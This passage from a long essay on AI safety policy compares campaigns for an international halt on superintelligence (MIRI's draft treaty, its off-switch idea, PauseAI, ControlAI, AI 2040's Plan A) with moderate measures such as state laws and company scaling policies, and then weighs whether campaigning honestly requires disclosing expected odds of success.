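MIRI's plan for such a moment is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It would restrict AI training according to the number of arithmetic operations used, which is a rough guide to how capable a model will be. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. Companies have already passed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

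Inspectors can't enforce such a limit unless they know where the AI chips are. A coalition led by the United States and China would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and would track new ones from the few companies that make them. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, other governments would first impose sanctions and could eventually disrupt its projects.

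The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but think it is necessary, because better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. If negotiators kept the training limit but dropped the research ban to win support, then after five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit could achieve what would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today, 243 times the limit. A compromise that seems to keep most of the treaty could therefore lose most of its effect, which is the strongest support for MIRI's complaint about bargaining. This could happen even sooner, since a December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested that the cost of catching up with existing capabilities might be falling 60-fold a year. At that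 rate, the limit would reach the same point in under a year and a half.

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only under conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus about which methods work. They admit that the world would lose beneficial uses of AI in the meantime, that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They accept these losses and risks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous and would itself concentrate power among very few people.

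They also say that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, so they propose adopting it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, as countries have often done in arms control. This makes the plan more realistic, but it brings back the problem MIRI hoped to avoid, because the early stages are partial measures and governments could stop at any of them.

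A technical plan goes out of date sooner than Friedman's ideas, which could stay useful for decades. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today. If they wait, chips will spread, states may build secret facilities, and new methods may depend less on large training runs. Once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments would also have to control how people use it, which is more intrusive than controlling training. MIRI's team has kept working on these problems, and in 2026 it published studies of training runs secretly spread across many locations and of what happens to limits on training when models gain ability by computing for longer as they answer.

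American and Chinese negotiators would surely write their own text, so the draft is more useful as evidence that governments could verify a halt and as a list of what they would need to build first.

### The off-switch

MIRI's 2024 strategy described its fallback, the off-switch, as "a less dramatic request" than a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), MIRI's comparison of four government responses, made the off-switch part of its preferred plan.

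MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the reasons for rejecting the other three options. Even if the United States won a race to build superintelligence, it couldn't steer the systems it had built, and the AI would probably end up with the power. Light regulation would leave the important decisions to the companies. If countries threatened to sabotage one another's projects, they would need to spot dangerous ones in time, and the threats could lead to war.

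An off-switch would combine legal authority to shut down AI projects, technology to monitor them, and institutions to check that nobody was continuing in secret. Building these could take years, so a government that started only after a disaster might finish too late. MIRI thinks countries could begin without agreeing that a halt is necessary, since the ability to stop a potentially catastrophic technology should be uncontroversial. People who worry about terrorism or war could support the same monitoring.

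The off-switch is valuable because it keeps a later choice open. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance of a window, and that a prepared campaign would win a halt in 10% of windows without the off-switch and in 35% with it. The off-switch would then add five percentage points to the chance of a halt. If a halt adds 45 points to humanity's chance of survival, as in the earlier comparison of policies, the off-switch adds 2.25 points. With a 40% chance of adoption, working for it would be worth 0.9 points, the same as the campaign for a halt in that comparison. A pessimist who thinks other partial measures are nearly useless could therefore still work for this one.

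The example assumes that somebody will use the switch. MIRI itself says that leaders who don't understand the danger won't impose a strong halt. Having an off-switch wouldn't help them understand it, and might even reassure them enough to let companies go further than they otherwise would. The off-switch may also be more controversial than MIRI suggests, because it requires much of the same monitoring as the treaty. A country that would refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres during a halt has little reason to admit them before one. In response to fears about abuse of power, MIRI says the risk of abuse is relatively low if many countries build the system together, and greater if one country already dominates AI.

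On 18 March 2026 a cross-party group of British MPs proposed a national version. Their amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's input, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to lgonza, 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, and the House of Commons had not yet considered it when the assessment appeared. Even if the amendment passed, it would not enable Britain to stop a project abroad.

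### Whom to persuade

MIRI mostly tries to persuade policymakers, their advisers and the public by publishing. It plans for someone to hear about the danger in an interview or on social media, look for a fuller explanation in a book or on its website, and then follow its news. It hopes to reach advisers with national security experience, who are used to thinking about risk, but doesn't expect to convince most recognised AI experts. It leaves others to hold protests and to demonstrate frightening AI abilities.

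PauseAI tries to reach politicians through their voters. It had volunteers in more than 15 countries by 2026, and about 300 people joined its London march that February. It uses protests to show how many people care, and its online tool lets supporters email their representatives in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes don't mind if the emails are unpolished, because they think politicians judge emails by their number and the commitment behind them. The group seldom writes policy itself. It describes the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and says it would back a better one if it appeared.

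ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies against superintelligence, then informing every relevant person in the democratic process and asking them to take a stance. ControlAI's staff began by contacting British parliamentarians they had never met. Miotti says that the main obstacle is lack of awareness, and that each supporter makes the next one easier to win. PauseAI sees politicians' incentives as the main obstacle, so the two groups would explain Bricmont's hesitation differently.

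ControlAI also asks for something narrower than MIRI does. It wants to prohibit superintelligence and certain steps towards it, such as automated AI research, and to license other advanced AI. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* rejects a domestic ban on new data centres because foreign companies could continue and American ones could find ways around it. More people may accept a ban that leaves most AI alone. Scher and colleagues prefer a strict limit on training because nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities, and a company might discover only after training a system that it was forbidden.

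ControlAI's British campaign is the best available test of whether lawmakers act once informed. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, after more than 160 meetings run by about three staff. Nearly half of those who were not already supporters signed after a briefing. British subscribers to its mailing list had sent over 10,000 emails, but these produced only an estimated five to ten signatures. Lgonza and a co-author found that few British campaigns had recruited parliamentarians so quickly, though they declare a conflict of interest because their group collaborates with ControlAI.

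The statement recognises extinction as a risk and says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but it calls only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A lawmaker could sign it and still vote against a ban. Signing is also easier than opposing a minister or a large employer. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI. Lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the signatures will lead to legislation.

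## The case for asking for what can be won

*Pause For Thought*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a 2023 debate on pausing AI in which everyone thought the technology was dangerous and might even destroy the world. They still disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse. A person can share most of MIRI's worry and still campaign for much less than a halt. Critics accuse some of these moderates of hiding their real views, but the case for seeking less doesn't depend on how candid they are.

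### Wanting a pause and asking for less

In *We're Not Ready*, published in October 2023, Holden Karnofsky wanted nearly as much as MIRI does. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would stop making general-purpose AI more capable, stop building the chips most useful for training it, and stop research into algorithms that could help. It would start again only when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and it might then have to stop again. He thought this could take decades. But he was undecided about whether to campaign for any particular policy, and was spending much of his time persuading AI companies to adopt conditional commitments.

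Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. One reader wondered how much this explained his conclusion. Readers can weigh his reasons without knowing the answer.

His forecast was less certain than MIRI's. He estimated that if companies built extremely powerful AI soon and in roughly the current way, the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, was between 10% and 90%. The middle of that range is on the steep part of the success curve, where even a modest law can add several percentage points to the chance of survival.

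Early laws can also make later ones easier to write. Officials who receive reports of AI accidents learn what to look for, and legislators settle on definitions that a stricter law can reuse. Karnofsky thought even his ideal global pause would be very hard to design. He hopes that people facing hard design problems will make a first attempt, learn from its faults and try again. A group that refuses everything short of the complete policy gives up the chance to learn this way.

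A campaign for a halt may fail and leave no law, but Karnofsky was more worried about a campaign that partly succeeds. Some countries might stop AI development while researchers moved to others. Governments might ban large training runs but let companies keep collecting chips and improving their algorithms. If the ban then ended, perhaps because its supporters seemed to have raised a false alarm, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused. Rules with many loopholes would depend on companies' honesty, so the most careful people might leave AI development while the least careful raced ahead.

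He didn't think every partial pause would be harmful. He guessed that an American law against training anything larger than the biggest existing models would probably do good if it had broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first and the law placed no limits on chips or algorithms, because it would show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously. But he guessed that a pause by executive order would do harm, since the next president would probably cancel it. He had little confidence in either guess, but they suggest that he cared more about whether a pause would last than about how strict it was at the start. That gives campaigners a reason to build support before they demand much. It is also a reason to do what PauseAI does, and Karnofsky thought that at least somebody should campaign for a pause, partly to find out how far the public would go.

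### Company promises

Karnofsky's preferred compromise was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to pause if it lacks the safeguards those abilities require. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023. Karnofsky thought these policies could attract people who would reject an immediate pause. People who find the danger far-fetched, or who expect safety research to keep up with it, can make this promise because they don't expect to have to pause. Once they had all agreed that some conditions would justify a pause, they could argue about making those conditions stricter.

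He saw a risk that governments would treat company policies as sufficient, and said they weren't. He expected regulation to be necessary and thought it should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. He argued that company policies would serve as a minimum if the public demanded strong laws, and that a conditional promise to pause would be much better than nothing if it didn't.

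Readers disagreed about how firm Anthropic's promise was. One complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, for how long, and what would allow it to resume. A defender replied that the conditions were very clear, but thought that they and the safeguards were not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. Another reader found only one specific condition in the passages the defender had quoted, since the others seemed to leave the matter to experts.

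In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company has the most to lose from pausing in a close race, which is also when the public most needs it to keep the promise. Critics had warned in 2023 that if a company had to pause by itself, the competitive pressure that had made it build such systems would also push it to avoid stopping and to resume too early.

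Karnofsky's argument depended on a company keeping its promise without a law requiring it to, and Anthropic kept this one for less than two and a half years. The policy had some effect while it lasted. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic followed its rules in applying stricter security and stronger safeguards against weapons misuse to its new model, Claude Opus 4. The practice of publishing such policies continued because legislators began to require it.

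### What state legislatures passed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, had already dropped a proposed new state regulator to win votes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

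A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and must not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The law doesn't require outside audits or a shutdown capability, and it doesn't prohibit companies from releasing dangerous models.

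New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments replaced most of the bill with rules close to California's. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee the law.

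Even SB 1047 required little compared with a halt. Its duties began at 10²⁶ training operations, a hundred times the threshold at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. SB 53 requires even less. A company decides what to promise in its framework, and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and didn't prevent the change.

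This record supports MIRI's fear that lawmakers will bargain a safety law down until it no longer works. In both states, the governor rejected the clause that could have stopped a company from releasing a model and accepted those requiring companies to publish documents and report accidents. A moderate can reply that the realistic alternative in 2025 was no law, and that companies must now tell officials about incidents they could previously have kept secret. Both views can be right, because a reporting law can be better than no law and still be almost useless to someone who expects the first serious incident to kill everyone.

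A weak law may also make legislators less willing to pass a strong one. They have limited time, and those who have voted for one AI safety law can tell worried constituents that they have dealt with the problem. Newsom made a version of this argument in his remark about a false sense of security, although he used it against a stronger bill than the one he later signed. So far, California's law doesn't seem to have ended interest in AI safety legislation. New York passed its own law, and by September 2026 Congress had a bill to ban superintelligence. But New York's law ended up similar to California's, which suggests that the first law to pass can become the most that companies and governors will accept elsewhere.

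### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

Some proposals go much further than these laws without demanding a full stop. The most detailed is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the United States and China, but the two governments delay it to 2040. The group calls this Plan A.

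Alexander, who helped write Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how a deal could work between governments that don't trust each other. As in the treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted, the governments would control the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones (Plan A estimates that they could find 98.5%). The chips would go into licensed data centres that each side could inspect. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion.

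Under the plan, the world stops training new models while the two governments negotiate, then resumes under a capability limit that both governments raise at the same rate. Companies have to reveal how they train their systems, though they can keep the finished models private. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses development, with AI about as capable as the best human experts. Companies keep these systems in secure data centres and use them to work on alignment, and humanity builds superintelligence only once that work has succeeded.

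The authors think a full stop, which they call Plan S, would probably collapse before anyone had solved alignment. Alexander points out that the main US-Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted about three decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A government could also use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed to build a dangerous system in secret, though the authors think this would take somewhat more than ten years. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would steadily reduce the computing power a cheat needed. If the deal is going to end anyway, the authors would rather use the time to make progress under supervision.

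They don't claim to be certain of this. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a passage saying that people should prefer Plan S if they think the deal would be stable and that building more capable systems early would be dangerous or do little for safety. In a discussion of the plan, one author told a critic that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The disagreement with MIRI is therefore partly about diplomacy and partly about whether somewhat stronger AI can help researchers align much stronger AI.

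Plan A creates a danger that a full stop avoids. If computing power keeps growing during the slowdown and the deal then fails, the companies could resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much of it. To guard against this, Plan A would make each side's new data centres vulnerable to the other. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its computers rather than let its rival seize them. This safeguard seems fragile because it requires governments to carry out an extremely expensive threat during a crisis.

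The critic who discussed Plan S objected that someone would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that publishing research would bring this closer. They wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research as they restrict knowledge about nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks, but said he was open to them if there was enough political will. Another reader asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both learned such an algorithm by inspecting each other's laboratories. Either government could then use it covertly, so keeping research secret might delay the danger for everyone else but make the deal less stable.

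The AI Futures Project asks for less than a permanent stop, but its odds are still poor. The group puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and Kokotajlo thinks the plan would still carry about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. On those figures, the chance that governments adopt the plan and it avoids catastrophe is between about 4% and 17%. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve these problems in time. He defended publishing the plan much as MIRI defends its own demand. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," he said in Axios' *First look*, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Alexander says the plan is also meant to set a minimum standard, so that people can ask politicians who propose something else whether they have any idea where it leads and whether that would be at least as good.

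### Planning for different amounts of political will

A group that doesn't know how far governments will go can prepare a plan for each possibility. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* recommends sketching several futures before working out any of them in detail, because the earliest branches cover the most probability. The essay calls Barnett and Scher's comparison of four government responses the broadest such plan published. These MIRI researchers have therefore done much of what this approach requires, although they concluded that governments should build an off-switch and impose a halt.

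Kokotajlo's team also has proposals for governments that aren't yet alarmed, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and hiring more people who understand AI. Another proposal would limit the share of its computing power that a company can use for research, perhaps to 20%, and reserve the rest for customers. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects slower progress in the United States to slow China too, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones.

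Campaigners for a pause usually avoid asking one country to act alone. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander wrote a satirical dialogue about opponents who keep attacking a unilateral pause that almost nobody wants, and quoted PauseAI and Yudkowsky asking for an international one. Kokotajlo is proposing limits rather than a unilateral pause, but those limits would still expose him to the objection these opponents raise. A demand for an international halt avoids that objection, but it requires two governments to agree.

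In July 2026 employees of several leading AI companies signed an open letter with an even smaller request. They wanted companies and governments to prepare ways to coordinate in future, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Mowshowitz strongly supported this request, and thought the letter showed that many employees expected automated AI research to speed up soon and were terrified of what would follow.

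*The Scramble*, an essay from September 2026, describes what such preparation might involve. It imagines a president who suddenly becomes frightened of superintelligence and calls AI executives and security advisers to an emergency meeting. It predicts that this meeting would be more like the Cuban Missile Crisis than the negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to come into force, whereas in the missile crisis about fifteen people made the main American decisions over thirteen days with poor information. The aim would be to stop before recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress becomes too fast for people to control.

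| Stage | Length | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble | 2 to 4 weeks | Decide to act and negotiate a first deal |
| Interim deal | About 3 months | Restrict the largest data centres and check them with spies, satellites and inspectors |
| Durable deal | Open-ended | Bring in other countries and use better ways to verify compliance |
| Safe superintelligence | Optional | Proceed if people know how to do it safely and enough of them agree |

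American companies would sign a charter setting out what they would not do and how they would check one another. The president could start before China agreed, because China would need, by the author's guess, 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States had stopped. But the author thinks the United States should not go far without China.

The essay is mainly about what to do before the emergency. The author estimates that fewer than 100 people work full time on checking compliance with AI agreements, and wouldn't be surprised if the number grew a hundredfold or more after a first deal. Elaborate cryptographic methods can therefore wait for the money and staff that would follow. The author wants today's specialists to work on things officials could use and trust immediately, such as inspection procedures, satellite monitoring and a memo for the president. One reader suggested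 an especially simple check, in which inspectors would walk through a large data centre to confirm that it lacks the networking equipment needed to train a large model. This would reveal few secrets, but researchers could still use the computers to look for better algorithms.

Another reader thought the hardest task came before the scramble, because somebody in power has to decide to call the meeting. None of the preparations in the essay would prompt that decision. Groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI are trying to create the alarm that could lead to it, so this more moderate plan may depend on louder campaigners succeeding.

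### Pausing now or later

*The Scramble* suggests that the danger is close, but says there is no political will for governments to pause now. It also says it was good that nobody paused between 2022 and 2025, because people benefited from AI in those years and researchers gained experience with advanced systems that may help them with alignment. But it argues that the time to pause is getting close, because the risks are beginning to outweigh what people can learn by continuing.

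Readers challenged both halves of this answer. One wasn't convinced that politicians would find a complicated agreement to proceed slowly any more acceptable than a plain stop. The same reader thought most of the past year's valuable safety papers had used smaller or older models, so researchers would have lost little if companies had stopped. The reader also thought people inside the companies were mostly learning to hide flaws in their systems without fixing the causes.

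A different reader argued that pausing now is simpler and more robust than agreeing to pause later at just the right moment. The second plan requires people to recognise when the condition for stopping has been met, and the essay itself lists how they would do so among the questions a president would need to answer. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but an error of a year in either direction would not be surprising. Governments that stop too early lose some benefits and some research, but everyone in this debate thinks those that stop too late may lose control permanently, which favours stopping with a wide margin.

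A late pause would also be harder to keep. When only a small step separates existing systems from dangerous ones, a country could gain an enormous advantage by cheating only briefly. Companies would have more money at stake, and Anthropic's change of policy shows how a promise about the future can weaken as competition increases.

The case for waiting is that an early pause might not last. Politicians who stopped AI before most people saw any danger might soon come under pressure to start again, and a failed pause could discredit the next one. This is a strong objection to imposing a pause without public support, for instance by presidential decree, but it has less force against campaigners for a halt, who are trying to win that support first.

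*Every Debate On Pausing AI* describes a compromise in which the United States and China would build the monitoring system now and agree on a red line that would trigger a pause, and on green lines for the safeguards that would allow development to resume. The red line would commit governments in advance, while MIRI's off-switch, which would need much of the same machinery, would leave the decision to stop for later. Governments could still argue about whether somebody had crossed the red line, or withdraw from the agreement as AI development neared it. But while Anthropic could rewrite its policy by itself, a government that abandoned a shared red line would have to expect its rival to start racing too.

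## Is it honest to campaign for a policy you expect to fail?

Kokotajlo openly says that governments will probably not adopt the plan he recommends. Not all campaigners are as open, and each side of the argument over a halt accuses the other of misleading the public. Some people think it is dishonest of MIRI to demand a halt it expects governments to refuse, while others object to people who would like the world to stop building more capable AI but lobby for accident reports instead.

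Groups face four separate charges in this dispute: demanding something they think will not happen, hiding how unlikely they think success is, demanding less than they think necessary, and overstating their confidence in disaster.

### What counts as deception

Huppert and Levine, researchers whose work Chicago Booth describes, define dishonesty as "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others". Their definition covers misleading people and dodging questions as well as lying. By that standard, a campaign is dishonest if it fosters false beliefs about what it wants, what its proposed policy would achieve or what it expects to happen.

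Demanding a policy you don't expect to get isn't necessarily dishonest, because a demand isn't a forecast. A defence lawyer can ask for an acquittal while expecting a conviction, and opposition politicians introduce bills that they know the government will vote down. But demanding a policy does imply that you think it should happen, so MIRI would be deceiving people if it called for a halt that it privately thought would be useless. It would also deceive them if it added a forecast it didn't believe, for example by promising supporters a ban within three years.

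A group that hides how likely it thinks it is to succeed may mislead people about what it expects. How much this matters depends on what they are deciding. A voter can judge whether a halt is a good idea without knowing whether MIRI expects to win one, but a student who is thinking of leaving medical school to campaign for one needs to know.

A group that demands less than it thinks necessary can be honest if it calls the policy a first step. Karnofsky did this when he promoted companies' promises to pause but said they weren't sufficient. But a group misleads officials if it lets them think a weak law would deal with the danger, or if it gives them reasons that aren't its own.

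Overstating your confidence in disaster is the clearest case of deception, since the forecast is the main reason a campaign for a halt gives people to support it. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sounds more certain than Soares did in October 2026, when he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%. The two can be consistent, because the title only covers what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence. If he thinks one would be 95% likely to kill everyone, and there is a 53% chance that somebody builds it within the decade, the overall risk is just over 50%. But a campaigner who thinks a superintelligence would be only 25% likely to kill everyone, and repeats the title because it's memorable, is misstating their own view.

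### Yudkowsky's case against comforting lies

In his "death with dignity" post, Yudkowsky imagined a questioner who wants to lie to keep everyone's spirits up. The questioner argued that calm people won't get in the way, and that a group that exaggerates how much hope there is will collect more resources from its supporters. Yudkowsky answered that if good people were liars, their words would convey no information, and they could no longer coordinate with others or with one another.

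Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think there is a 10% chance that a halt has become achievable, and then a campaigner announces that it has. If she would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 5% of the time when it was false, you should raise your estimate to 67%. If she would say so 80% of the time when it was false, to cheer people up, you should raise it only to 11%, so you learn almost nothing from her announcement, even if she means it this time.

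Yudkowsky worried most about the moment when an unexpected opportunity appeared. The people ready for it would need others to act with them quickly. If they had spent years deceiving those others, they would first have to undo the deception, and he asked why anybody would believe them by then.

This argument is strong because it applies even if nobody catches the lie. A group that tells its supporters every year that it can win has no way to let them know when its chances improve. Econlib points out that even a selfish person has a similar reason to be truthful, because people are more likely to believe someone known for it. The argument is weaker against exaggeration that everybody expects. If a campaign always doubled its odds, supporters could learn to halve them, but they can't correct for a group that says the same hopeful thing whatever the odds are.

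### Is silence allowed?

A group can avoid lying about its chances by not mentioning them. Under Yudkowsky's argument about signals, silence does less damage than a lie. A group that has never given odds can still do so when something changes, and its listeners will have no false statement to unlearn.

Yudkowsky did object to silence about the danger itself. He thought that in worlds where humanity survived, it would be partly because people talked about the danger, even if this made others panic. His objection doesn't settle whether a group that talks freely about the danger must also disclose how likely its campaign is to succeed.

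Whether such a campaign is honest should depend on what the group asks for. A placard or petition doesn't need to state the odds of success, but a campaign that asks for someone's savings or career should meet at least the standard for companies that sell shares to the public, which have to disclose facts that would change a reasonable investor's decision. Fundraisers usually sound hopeful, so donors who hear nothing about the odds will probably assume fairly ordinary ones. If donors assume a one in five chance of success and the group privately believes one in fifty, the group is profiting from a mistake it could correct in a sentence, which is close to deceiving them.

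An organisation can tell donors roughly how likely it thinks success is without giving a precise figure. MIRI did this in 2024 when it wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity. In its December 2025 appeal, it told donors that the situation was "not hopeless", which is true of nearly any chance of success above zero. A donor who read only that phrase could be far more optimistic than MIRI. It would have been better to repeat the 2024 statement in the appeal.

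### The charge against moderates

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour thought the moderates were the dishonest ones. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they described hearing from many people who thought that stopping progress towards general AI would be great but infeasible, and who therefore asked for something feasible. These people expected to lose influence if they sounded too extreme, so they were tactical about what they said, though they avoided outright lies. Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably lead people to believe false things is lying, whatever your intentions.

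Leahy and Alfour said this behaviour had been one of the biggest obstacles to their own lobbying. People kept telling them they were in a minority and that most of the AI safety community thought it acceptable for companies to keep building more powerful systems. They blamed the enthusiasm for responsible scaling policies, the conditional promises to pause that Karnofsky favoured. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used such a policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme position. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that Paul Christiano ran, had called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground". Leahy and Alfour argued that people who feel trapped by the Overton window set it themselves, because others judge what is reasonable by what these people say.

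They wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to announce jointly that a sane world would stop all progress towards general AI, and that there is a more than 10% chance that everyone dies if it doesn't stop. They also accused people who stayed silent of lying for personal gain, arguing that silence kept them influential.

Christiano, whom they accused of the "loudest silence", denied hiding his views. He said he often pointed out that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this seemed costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

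Other readers doubted that moderates held the belief Leahy and Alfour attributed to them. One who was friendly with many of the people they criticised said many of those people expected policies other than a pause to bring the risk below 10%. This reader thought good scaling rules, enforced by a regulator, could reduce it to under 5%, partly by stopping development if necessary. People who believe this aren't concealing a wish to stop immediately. Seth Herd, another reader, thought most serious safety researchers believed that the world should shut everything down, that it can't, and that trying and failing could make extinction more likely. They therefore don't know what to demand, and a short public statement leaves little room to explain why.

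Readers also objected to the definition of lying. One cited the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied what people can expect one another to mention in conversation. If a man doesn't tell you he takes a weekly iron supplement, you will probably assume he doesn't, but nobody would call his silence a lie. An omission therefore has to be relevant to count as deception. This doesn't excuse someone who advises a government on AI without mentioning that they would prefer to stop AI development, since that is obviously relevant.

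In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour defined a lie as anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He accepted that people can lie by accident, and that some lies are justified or harmless, such as lying to a murderer about where your friend is or bluffing in a game. But he wanted much stricter standards for public statements about extinction.

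Alfour's definition of lying ignores intent, which makes it easier to show that moderates lie but harder to condemn them for it. Someone can mislead people by accident, without being motivated by cowardice or personal gain. The definition also covers people on his own side. Yudkowsky lied, by that definition, when he let anxious readers believe that his post was an April Fools' joke. A campaign for a halt would also be lying if its cheerful appeals predictably made donors overestimate its chances.

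Critics also complained that ControlAI didn't disclose who ran it. In 2023 it sent a truck around Parliament Square in London. The truck showed a video of Christiano giving his estimates of the risk of catastrophe, and had an attack on responsible scaling on the back. ControlAI's website didn't then say who was behind it. An ARC employee asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection with the campaign, and the website later named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as its director. Another reader defended anonymous political speech as a protection against unfair retaliation. That argument can justify anonymity for a vulnerable individual, but it is weaker for a campaign that accuses others of concealment.

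Eli Tyre, who agreed with most of the essay but not with its framing, made a more careful version of the charge. He had spoken with a number of people in or near AI policy while evaluating a grant. He thought many of them said things they believed but left out other important beliefs that would sound too extreme. For example, they argued for regulation on the grounds that AI could help somebody make a biological weapon. They do fear this, but an official who hears only that argument won't learn about their other fears.

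The discussion then turned to a Senate hearing at which Senator Gary Peters asked three witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI. One witness, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND Corporation, said he didn't know. Tyre thought this answer was misleading at best if Matheny held the views Tyre expected him to hold. A reader who had watched the recording thought Peters was asking how soon the danger might come, and that Matheny was honestly uncertain. Nobody can settle this without knowing what Matheny believed, which is a good reason to criticise the practice and be slow to call a particular person a liar.

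### Soares on courage

Nate Soares made a similar complaint two years later in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thought many people who understood the danger, especially in Washington, were being cowardly about what they said, and he wanted them to name the problem that worried them. In his view, a person who fears superintelligence shouldn't talk only about terrorists and bioweapons, or call the danger a small chance of something terrible if they think the chance is substantial. They can tell a senator politely what they believe, offer to explain it, and work with the senator on other things in the meantime. Soares would even count it as courageous for the head of an AI company to say that governments should shut down every such company, including his own, if that is what he believes.

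Much of his evidence comes from private meetings. At one dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, possibly starting in as little as three years.

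Soares also described the response to advance copies of his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Most people they reached through distant personal connections endorsed it, and supporters included the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. When they emailed famous people without an introduction, few replied. Most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately had endorsed it publicly.

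These responses are evidence about whether candour persuades people, not about whether less candid campaigners deceive them. The dinner is more relevant, because the guests apparently chose a worry they thought would sound acceptable. But it is one conversation, and Soares couldn't share all the details of such meetings.

His other example was SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He thought it would look "fishy" for people who expected everyone to die to propose a law about annual safety reports. The bill would in fact have required much more than reports. One of the drafters, a friend of his, thought the veto showed that the bill was already slightly too controversial. Soares admitted that each of them could interpret the veto to fit what they already believed. The book's endorsements later surprised his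 friend, who remained unsure whether a bolder bill would have been better.

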